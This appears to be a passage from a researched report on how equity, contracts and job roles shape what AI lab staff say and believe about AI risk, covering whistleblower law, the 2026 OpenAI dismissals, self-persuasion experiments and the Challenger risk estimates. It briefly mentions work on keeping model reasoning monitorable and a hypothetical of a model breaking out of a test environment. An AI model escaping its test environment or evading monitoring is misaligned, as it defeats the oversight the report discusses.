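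The clause could have had an effect even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, because people who signed to protect their equity gave the company no reason to cancel it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern. As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic's terms did not threaten vested equity. They suggest that the practice was partly a legal habit, since lawyers put similar clauses into severance agreements in many industries.

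### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked the labs to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
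2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising a concern have failed.

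The signatures suggest that former employees felt freer to speak openly than current ones. Seven people signed by name, and six of them had already left the company they were associated with. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind and said he had no particular complaint about his employers. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

Two years later, 330 people at OpenAI signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day, 272 of them by name. Staff had probably become less afraid of speaking, but the risks also differed, because the 2024 letter criticised the labs, while OpenAI had helped to draft the 2026 petition.

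### What the law protects now

California gave the signers part of what they wanted. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law counts only very severe risks as catastrophic, for example a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee can sue if the lab punishes her for a protected report. She has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the lab then has to prove by clear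 and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, similar to the one SB 1047 would have required.

This partly meets the first two demands. SB 53 forbids contracts that would stop protected employees from making these reports, but it doesn't give everyone a right to criticise the company. It also leaves out journalists, the public and independent evaluators, so it does little for the other two demands.

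A product engineer who discovers a serious danger has less protection than a safety researcher who does. California's general whistleblower statute protects her if she tells the government or a manager about something she thinks is illegal, but she may have no protection if the danger is legal. Most people at a lab, including many who build its models, have the same limited protection.

Federal law mainly protects people who report specific kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of public companies who report suspected shareholder fraud. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, no company, public or private, may stop people from reporting possible violations to the agency. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would also cover reports of dangers to public safety, but Congress had not passed it by the end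 of that year.

Anthropic's listing may therefore have given its staff a new form of protection. The company has now made detailed statements to investors about its safety work, and an engineer who reasonably believes one of them is false could report it as securities fraud, even if she isn't a safety researcher. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were already part of listed companies. OpenAI is the only one of the five main labs that isn't, so its staff have the least protection of this kind.

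### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), though news stories from 9 October, such as Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), can give the impression that they had just happened. The three published a letter on 8 October, and the company replied the next day.

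All three had recently been outspoken. On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Balesni wrote on X that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement. About three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

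OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not say what each person had done (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). An employer may have good reasons to withhold such details, including the privacy of the people it dismissed, but without them outsiders can't check OpenAI's account.

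In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three give a separate explanation for each case:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X.
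- Balesni was working with other labs on commitments to keep models monitorable, which means making sure that people can still follow a model's reasoning and spot a dangerous plan. He said that he had kept board members and senior executives informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.
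- Wang had access to an executive's email because she had needed it for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove the access, that it had failed to do so, and that she had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. They said they had no motive, because the article had undermined their work.

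The reports differ on METR's part in the dispute. The Straits Times reports that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, while Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. Both could be accurate if OpenAI objected to how Korbak shared certain information but not to his work with METR.

The three researchers' public opinions do not explain their dismissals well, because several colleagues made similar statements in the same week and OpenAI is not known to have dismissed any of them. Unlike most of those colleagues, Korbak and Balesni regularly discussed the company's work with outsiders. Wang's case seems to have been about an inbox. The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI let employees say that AI might kill everyone but was much stricter about how they handled internal information.

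But that limit matters a lot to safety researchers. An employee can say that the risk is above 10%, but she cannot share the test result that frightened her, which would be more persuasive than the number alone. Balesni had stated his estimate openly and still could not have published all the evidence behind it.

The case also shows a gap in SB 53. Korbak and Balesni worked on safety, so the law would probably have barred OpenAI from punishing them if they had told the attorney general about a catastrophic danger. But it does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, even when the company has invited the evaluator in.

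Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported in 2024 that OpenAI had previously fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising concerns about its security.

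This could mean that OpenAI uses its information rules to remove critics. It could also mean that safety researchers break those rules more often because their work involves more outsiders, or that the press pays more attention when they do. A record of everyone OpenAI has dismissed for mishandling information would help show which explanation is right, but the company has not published one.

Korbak and colleagues were most worried about the remaining employees. They wrote that employees could no longer tell what was allowed, and asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. The dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because those who don't know the reasons have to guess what they can do without risking their jobs.

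### Researchers who are hard to replace

The most sought-after researchers risk much less by speaking out. Curi reports that they get favourable vesting schedules and that company policies leave them largely free to post their views on X and criticise rivals. Some, including critics of Greg Brockman's political donations, have repeatedly and publicly opposed company strategy and kept their jobs.

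Researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, according to Curi, and a lab may now need their support as well as its executives' for any agreement with the government or a rival lab.

A researcher's bargaining power depends on what other employers would pay. Suppose Lena and Omar both see a 5% chance of losing their jobs if they criticise their lab. Lena has $2 million in unvested shares and no other offer, so speaking costs her $100,000 on average. Omar has $50 million in unvested shares, but two rival labs would make up the loss, so speaking costs him almost nothing. His employer knows this too, so it is less likely to dismiss him.

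Labs have changed their terms so that newer staff, too, lose less equity if they leave, mainly to attract them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new employees must stay six months before any equity vests. Anthropic still had such a rule when Coxon resigned.

This power has limits. Korbak and Balesni were well-known specialists who could probably find other work easily, but that did not save their jobs. Being hard to replace also matters most for people who make models more capable, because rival labs bid most heavily for them. If pretraining experts can speak more safely than safety researchers, the people who know most about the dangers may have less bargaining power than those who know most about building the models.

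### How to read silence

By late 2026, executives and leading researchers could say that AI might cause a catastrophe without losing their positions. A less sought-after employee took a greater risk if she criticised the company by name, particularly before her shares had vested. Sharing internal evidence outside the few legally protected channels could end anyone's career at a lab.

A person's silence is more informative when they had little to lose by speaking. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 500 are very worried, and only worried people ever speak out. If they have little to lose and 40% of the worried ones speak, 300 of the 800 who stay silent are very worried, or about 38%. If they have a lot to lose and only 2% of the worried ones speak, 490 of the 990 who stay silent are very worried, or 49%. That is close to the 50% among all researchers, so in that case silence is almost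 no evidence of what a person thinks.

The silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they were content. If a star researcher kept quiet in autumn 2026, that is somewhat better evidence that he was not alarmed, though he may just dislike publicity. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could have said almost anything about AI risk without losing his job. His dismissive remarks are unlikely to reflect fear of shareholders, although his fortune still depends on Meta's share price.

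Executives' silence about their own products is harder to interpret. A chief executive who thinks his newest model is dangerous might say nothing because lawyers are still checking the facts, because he hopes to fix the problem quietly, or because he wants to sell the model. His remarks about AI in general would probably be much the same in each case.

Employees have mostly used their names when giving opinions but not when describing evidence. In September, Hubinger and Marks said under their own names how worried they were. In November, nearly eight weeks after OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, the people who told Mills how unreleased models had behaved in internal tests stayed anonymous.

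## Experiments on incentives, advocacy and belief

Shares and contracts can keep insiders quiet without changing what they think. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a job has also changed someone's beliefs, because they can't see what that person would have believed in a different job. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by assigning roles at random, since a consistent difference in belief between the groups must then come from the role. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) describes how people who have to argue for a position tend to convince themselves of it.

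### Learning one's side before the evidence

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment about a motorcyclist who sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and one played the motorcyclist while the other played the driver. A judge had read the same pages and awarded $30,560, but the participants did not know this. They guessed the award, said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement, and then had up to half an hour to try to agree on one.

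*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) reports that participants earned an extra dollar if their guess came within $5,000 of the judge's award. A bad guess could also cost them money in the negotiation, because both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes they failed to settle. Participants therefore had good reason not to let their hopes influence their guesses.

The researchers told some pairs which side they were on before they read the file, and told the others only after they had read it and written down both estimates. Pairs who knew their roles first disagreed much more about what the judge would do. Schwardmann and colleagues put the effect at 0.93 standard deviations for the predicted award and 1.09 for the fair settlement, in a sample of 94. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found effects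 of 0.39 and 0.65, which are on average about half the original size but still substantial.

The timing matters because people who read the file before learning their role had no reason to favour either side. Someone who reads it as the motorcyclist will probably pay more attention to the driver's mistakes and remember them better. The pairs who learned their roles after reading it had just as much money at stake when they bargained but were more likely to settle. This is probably because, as Autor explains, people find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to change a fair estimate they have already made.

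Sam Altman was warning about AI before OpenAI existed, so he resembles the participants who read the file before learning which side they were on. A graduate who first studies the risk after joining a lab is more like the participants who learned their side first. But almost all the evidence about today's models arrived after today's executives took their jobs, so having formed a view before they had a stake may not protect them from bias for long.

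The motorcyclist and the driver each stood to gain from a particular result. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied people who only had to argue for one. Over six semesters, 391 law students held mock Supreme Court hearings in class on an insider trading case. Spamann assigned them, essentially at random, to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as the judge. Afterwards, more than half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's advocates. The student judges were in between.

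Most of these students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. Nobody paid them for accuracy, so this is weaker evidence about belief than the lawsuit, but the survey was anonymous and they had little reason to pretend. In two of the semesters, half the students first saw a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", which had no detectable effect.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the motorcycle case again with 98 business students and tested a more demanding exercise, asking half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. This cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they thought only their opponents would be biased.

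A lab could try the same thing by having executives write down the best case against releasing a model before they decide. This would probably do more good than a training course on bias.

### Public reports and private estimates

An executive who sounds calm in public might be hiding his fears or might be calm. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, designed an experiment that could separate these possibilities. They asked each participant for a public report, which could help the participant's side, and a private estimate, which earned money for accuracy.

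Suppose two groups argue for opposite sides. Let B be the gap between what they believe and S the extra gap that comes from deliberate exaggeration. Then

public gap = B + S, and private gap = B.

The private gap should be close to zero if people exaggerate but know the truth, and about as large as the public gap if they believe what they say.

Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each of them. Everyone got the same information. The agents advised on price in a report that both the buyer and the seller saw. They were also asked to give the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, as impartial as they could make it. Eight accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose estimate came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

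| Agent working for | Public: most the buyer should pay | Public: least the seller should accept | Private: value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $12.6m | $9.4m | $9.8m |
| Seller | $20.0m | $16.2m | $17.6m |
| Gap | $7.4m | $6.8m | $7.8m |

The private gap was as large as the public ones, so S was about zero on this simple model. The comparison is rough, because the public questions were about negotiating limits and the private one was about value. But if the agents had known the truth and merely exaggerated for their clients, the private gap would have been much smaller.

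Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would give them future business. The agents on a fixed fee gained nothing by favouring their client, yet their private estimates were also skewed in the client's favour. The pay scheme had no statistically significant effect on private estimates.

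Money did affect what agents told their clients in the public reports. About half of the agents in the first two groups endorsed their client's valuation without changes, compared with 17% of those hoping for future business. When that last group suggested changes, two-thirds were for a more extreme price. Working for one side was enough to change what agents believed. However, there were only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money on belief.

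Other experiments did find that incentives affected people's own judgments. *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a study in which people took an intellectual test and then learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. They became more confident in their results, even though they had to bet on those results and could lose money by being overconfident. Schwardmann and colleagues put the increase at six percentage points. They also list a study of 99 people by Chen and Gesche, in which a commission for recommending an investment made advisers about 17 points more likely to choose it for themselves.

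Moore and colleagues repeated their experiment with 112 new people and paid every agent a fixed fee. The private gap was $5.2 million this time. It made no significant difference whether agents got to know their clients or never met them.

They also gave accounting problems without clear answers to 139 professional auditors. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, while those who imagined working for an outside investor approved them 21% of the time. This suggests that whom they work for can sway even experienced professionals. But the auditors earned nothing for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether they believed their answers.

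The agents underestimated their own bias. In the first version of the company sale, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their private estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the second version, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were. An executive may therefore sincerely believe that his shares don't affect his judgment and still be wrong.

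The private estimates may still overstate how much the agents' beliefs had changed. An agent who had just recommended $20 million might not have wanted to contradict himself in front of the experimenters for $3. Agents may also have started from the client's own figure and adjusted it too little, although their role still affected their estimates after the researchers accounted for that figure.

Chief executives have often spoken publicly about AI risk, but outsiders lack the experiment's other measure, a private estimate rewarded for accuracy. Rewards wouldn't work for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would survive to be paid for correctly predicting it and no panel of experts knows the right answer. A lab could instead pay executives and researchers for accurate forecasts of nearer events, such as whether a model will break out of a test environment in the next six months.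 If executives expected fewer incidents than researchers who had seen the same test results, the two groups would probably differ in what they believe, not just in what they say.

Moore's results also limit what private messages can show. An executive who sounds the same in emails as in Senate testimony is probably not hiding his views, but his job could still have shaped them, because someone who has persuaded himself will say the same thing in private and in public.

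### Debaters who came to believe their side

The private estimates in the company sale were worth only $3, and most of the participants were young people answering advertisements. Schwardmann and colleagues went to four international debating competitions to see whether self-persuasion also affects experienced people who badly want to win. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had debated for more than two years on average. The organisers randomly assigned them to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare.

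The researchers asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side. In a debate on a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion, which meant judging the strength of the case rather than their own skill. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

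Before anyone knew the motion, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After the 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7.2 percentage points apart on the facts and 5.9 points apart on which side had the stronger case. If a neutral person gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, a 7.2-point gap would mean roughly 53.6% for the side the statement helped and 46.4% for the other.

An hour of debate did not clearly bring the two sides closer. Afterwards, they were 5.1 points apart on the facts and 7.9 points apart on the strength of the case, but the changes from before the debate could have been due to chance. Debaters had learned from their opponents and could list more arguments for the other side than before. They still gave more weight to their own side's arguments, perhaps because they had spent longer looking for them.

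At the two online competitions, the prize was either €5 or €50. The larger prize did not reduce the gap on the facts. It may have reduced the gap on the strength of the case, from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the change was not statistically significant. If debaters had known the right answers but given ones that favored their side, the larger prize should have led more of them to answer truthfully.

Debaters' assigned side shifted their beliefs about the facts by about 0.26 standard deviations and their views on the strength of the case by about 0.23. It made little difference to how they divided money between charities before the debate, and only a small difference afterwards. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of what laboratory studies have typically found. Those studies may have found larger effects because researchers chose topics that produce them, or because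 journals preferred to publish such results. The effect was fairly consistent across competitions, with a gap in factual beliefs of 6.2 points at the two held in person and 7.8 at the two held online.

Executives have far more practice than students at arguing a case, but that may not reduce their bias much. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias as less experienced ones on factual statements, but just as much on which side had the stronger case. Estimating the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is more like judging which side has the stronger case, because nobody can look up the answer.

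Judges also gave higher scores to debaters who happened to believe in their assigned side. If this holds in business, investors and recruits will be drawn to founders who believe what they are saying. A lab could then end up with a chief executive who believes its case even if the job never changed his mind.

### What finance managers did with their own houses

Small prizes are a poor substitute for real-life stakes. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) instead studied what 400 mid-level managers in securitisation did with their own homes before American house prices crashed. Securitisation is the business of turning mortgages into investments that banks can sell. If these managers knew that a crash was coming and kept selling the investments, they should at least have protected their own money.

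Cheng and colleagues found the managers on the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their property deals through public records. They compared the managers with 400 analysts who covered other kinds of companies and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts were an especially useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom.

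The managers did not sell their homes faster than the analysts or lawyers did between 2004 and 2006. In 2005, at the height of the boom, they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for analysts and 8.2 for lawyers. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the difference from the analysts was statistically significant but the difference from the lawyers was not. Over the whole decade, the managers' property investments did significantly worse than those of either group.

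Managers whose employers' share prices did badly in the crisis also did particularly badly with their own homes. This is evidence against the idea that the worst-performing firms were full of people who privately knew better. Some probably did know, since lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people in the business called the investments garbage. But the average manager seems to have believed in the housing market.

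The records don't show whether managers bet against housing in other ways, such as by selling housing companies' shares short, although this would have been an expensive and imperfect hedge. The managers also weren't subprime borrowers, so their homes are weak evidence of what they thought about the riskiest mortgages. And the study covers only one boom and one crash, so nobody can repeat it as Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the lawsuit.

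The study also doesn't show that pay made the managers optimistic. Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't show why the managers were unaware of the bubble. People who already trusted the housing market may have been more likely to choose a career in mortgages. It may also have been impossible to recognise the bubble from the information available then.

It would be difficult to do the same study on AI leaders. A manager who expects house prices to fall can benefit by selling, but a founder who expects human extinction gains little by selling shares, because the money will be useless if he is right. The Anthropic co-founders who kept almost all their stock could therefore have had little fear of extinction or a great deal. Share sales would be better evidence of whether founders expect smaller disasters, such as an accident that ruins the company but doesn't kill them.

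### How far this applies to AI labs

People in these studies often believed the case they had to make, even when being wrong cost them money. This makes self-persuasion a serious explanation for differences between executives and researchers. An executive whose opinions suit the company may sincerely hold them.

It is harder to predict which way advocacy would move an AI executive's beliefs. The motorcyclist always wanted a bigger award, but a chief executive may want a senator to think AI is dangerous enough to regulate, a hospital to think it is safe enough to buy, and a researcher to think it is important enough to work on. An executive who tells one audience that AI is dangerous and another that it is safe might drift toward either view, or not at all.

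Self-persuasion should be strongest on the claims that an executive makes to every audience. At a frontier lab, one such claim is usually that the world is better off with this particular company among the leaders. Suppose a chief executive starts out believing that the risk of catastrophe is 20% whether or not her lab keeps building. After years of arguing that the lab makes AI safer, she might come to believe that the risk would be 23% if the lab stopped. She would then think that continuing cuts the risk by three points, but if asked for her p(doom), she would still say 20%.

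A survey comparing leaders' and staff members' p(doom) would not detect this change. It would be better to ask both groups how much the risk would rise or fall if their own lab paused for a year, or if a rival took the lead.

Staff also argue for positions as part of their jobs. A safety researcher spends much of the week arguing that a model might be dangerous, while a product engineer may spend it arguing that the same model is ready. The experiments suggest that this could push their beliefs in opposite directions. If a safety researcher then puts the risk at 30% and an executive puts it at 10%, we can't tell from the gap whose job has had more influence. Spamann similarly notes that when two randomly chosen groups of advocates give different predictions, one or both must be wrong.

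People at AI labs are not randomly assigned to their jobs, so part of any gap between leaders and technical staff could come from who chose which job. Spamann notes the same problem with practising lawyers, who lean towards their own clients' cases but partly choose which side to work for.

The participants held their roles for minutes, whereas executives hold theirs for years. The effect may not keep growing over that time. Spamann's students who had known their roles for five days were no more biased than the others, but they also had different reading material. Among the debaters, about four-fifths of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day, but nobody followed them for longer. Executives repeat the same arguments, which could entrench their beliefs, but they also see new evidence that could correct them.

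The size of the effect is just as uncertain. We can infer little from a seven-point gap around 50% about how far someone would move from an estimate of 10%, and factual gaps varied a lot between debating motions. Executives also have far more to gain from persuading people, and to lose from being wrong, than any student did. Of the four main studies, only the one on house purchases involved life-changing sums, and the managers in it still did not anticipate the crash.

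## Managers' and workers' risk judgments in other industries

In hospitals and air traffic control, managers have usually seen fewer safety problems than workers have. The gap is modest in most surveys, but NASA managers in the 1980s thought the chance of losing a Space Shuttle was about a thousand times lower than some engineers did.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every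 day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The engineers based their argument on counts of past failures. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, since new designs fail more often on their first few flights. He accepted that special care with parts and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Because the Shuttle had two boosters, even a 1 in 100 chance of failure for each would mean about a 1 in 50 chance of a booster failure on each launch.

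NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no people. In a 1985 safety analysis, they wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He reported no calculation behind management's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

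People also disagreed about the Shuttle's three main engines, which burned liquid fuel:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman's own rough estimate was at least a 1 in 500 chance of an unexpected failure per engine per mission, not counting faults that NASA already knew about and had not fixed. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He guessed that there would be at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds, and a mission lasted about 500 seconds.

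Rank doesn't explain all of these differences. Rocketdyne's engineers put the chance of failure at about 1/33 of what Marshall's engineers estimated, perhaps because they were judging their own company's product.

NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. Feynman already knew about Challenger when he wrote, so the 110 flights after it are a fairer test. The chance of losing at least one Shuttle on those flights would have been about 0.1% if the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, and about 67% if it had been 1 in 100. NASA had redesigned the boosters before those flights, which should have made them safer.

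Columbia broke up because foam from its external fuel tank had damaged its wing. Feynman had examined the boosters, engines and computers, but he noted that nobody had studied the tank or the orbiter in the same way. The engineers' estimate was about right even though the next disaster began with a part he had not examined.

### How NASA's managers became confident

Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints on several flights before Challenger's last. On one flight, the erosion went a third of the way through the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman thought this misused the term, because the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Similarly, a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through when a car drives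 over it.

Feynman found that the rules for the engines' turbine blades had loosened in a similar way. The original rule required two sample engines to run for twice the certified time without failing. NASA later limited one set of blades to 1,375 seconds of running time, a point at which inspectors had already found cracks. Each change came with a plausible argument, and he thought the underlying cause was that engineers could not meet the launch schedule under the old rules.

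The Shuttle's flight software was an exception. An independent group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and Feynman saw no sign that standards had slipped, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests.

Feynman gave two possible reasons for management's low figure. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its "perfection and success" to keep its funding. Or managers may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. In the terms used for AI labs, the first would be a misleading risk statement and the second a mistaken risk estimate. Feynman did not say which was right, and both may have been true of different managers.

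### Surveys of safety climate

NASA is a single case, and people remember it because the managers were so wrong. Surveys of safety climate, meaning shared perceptions of how seriously an organisation takes safety, give a better idea of what is normal.

Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008), in *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, analysed answers from 18,361 people at 92 hospitals and counted the "problematic" ones, which suggested that safety was not getting enough attention. Front-line workers gave problematic answers about 1.4 times as often as senior managers, a gap of 4.8 percentage points, and supervisors were in between. The raw shares were 17.6% for front-line workers and 12.4% for senior managers, according to *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

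The gap depended heavily on profession. Among nurses, 19.1% of front-line workers' answers were problematic, compared with 11.5% of senior managers' answers. Among physicians, the figures were 17.0% and 16.1%. The researchers thought the gap might be smaller among physicians because most who become managers still treat patients, while most other managers stop working at the bedside.

More recent figures from American hospitals also show a large gap. AHRQ's *2022 SOPS Hospital 2.0 Database Report Appendixes* gives the average share of favourable answers by job. Its managers group includes everyone from department supervisors to chief executives, and its physicians group includes trainees and physician assistants.

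| Subject of the questions | Managers | Nurses | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management's support for safety | 78% | 56% | 61% |
| How the unit responds to staff errors | 82% | 62% | 58% |
| Staffing and pace of work | 62% | 48% | 46% |
| Teamwork | 90% | 83% | 85% |
| Handing over patients and information | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| Average of all ten subjects | 81% | 67% | 65% |

Managers and nurses differed most about management itself, by 22 points, and not at all about handovers. The choice of hospitals is unlikely to explain why the gap varies so much by subject, although hospitals choose whether to submit their results and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* page warns that those that do don't represent all American hospitals.

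Researchers have found the same pattern in other countries. *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China* reports that 7.45% of managers' answers and 10.19% of physicians' answers were problematic, a ratio of about 1.4, as in the American study. *Exploring demographic and organisational variations in patient safety culture* reports that unit leaders and administrators in the operating theatres of six Norwegian hospitals gave the highest ratings on 12 of 13 measures.

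Managers' more favorable view of safety could be accurate, since front-line workers could be too pessimistic. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* compared staff opinions at 91 American hospitals with patient records that indicated possible safety failures. Patients were at lower risk where front-line staff thought the safety climate was better, but senior managers' opinions did not predict the risk. One reason could be that a hospital has few senior managers, so chance has more effect on their average answer. Still, the result gives some support to trusting front-line staff, at least when comparing one hospital with another.

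### Why people at the top see less danger

*Bad news may not reach senior leaders.* If engineers report 100 problems and each of three layers of management passes on 70% of what it hears, senior leaders will hear about only 34, even if nobody lies. The Challenger commission found that the officials who approved the launch did not know that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had opposed it because of the cold.

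Fear can also keep workers from reporting problems to their immediate manager. In the study by Singer and colleagues, 33.8% of front-line workers reported fear of blame or punishment for mistakes, compared with 18.8% of senior managers. *Safety culture and power* (Tear and Reader, 2018) covers 13,573 air traffic staff in 21 national organisations. Managers had a more positive view of safety culture than front-line staff, and the gap was wider in countries where people more readily accept hierarchy. The wider gap is what we would expect if staff who are reluctant to challenge a manager also withhold bad news.

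Filtering can't be the whole explanation. About 30% of respondents in the American hospital study said they had come across unsafe care, and AHRQ notes that this share varied little by rank. Many managers had seen problems for themselves but still viewed the safety climate more favorably than their staff did.

*Managers may have different information from workers, as well as less of it.* A hospital executive sees incident statistics from every ward but not the unreported near misses that a nurse sees. The Norwegian leaders were more than twice as likely as other staff to report adverse events, so they knew about at least some problems. They may have seen the reporting system working and assumed that it caught most problems. The small gap among physicians also fits this explanation, because physicians who manage and still see patients get both kinds of information.

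*People who identify with an organisation want to think well of it.* In *It's Lovely at the Top*, Treviño, Weaver and Brown (2008) surveyed randomly selected senior managers and lower-level employees at three firms. The managers viewed their firm's ethics significantly more positively than the employees did. Treviño and colleagues had predicted this because managers' jobs lead them to identify with the firm and so give them a reason to protect its image and their own. They also expected lower-level employees to be more cynical.

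In the 2022 hospital figures, managers agreed with nurses about handovers and disagreed with them most about whether management cared about safety. Identification explains this pattern better than ignorance does, because managers who didn't know what happened on the wards would probably be too optimistic about handovers as well.

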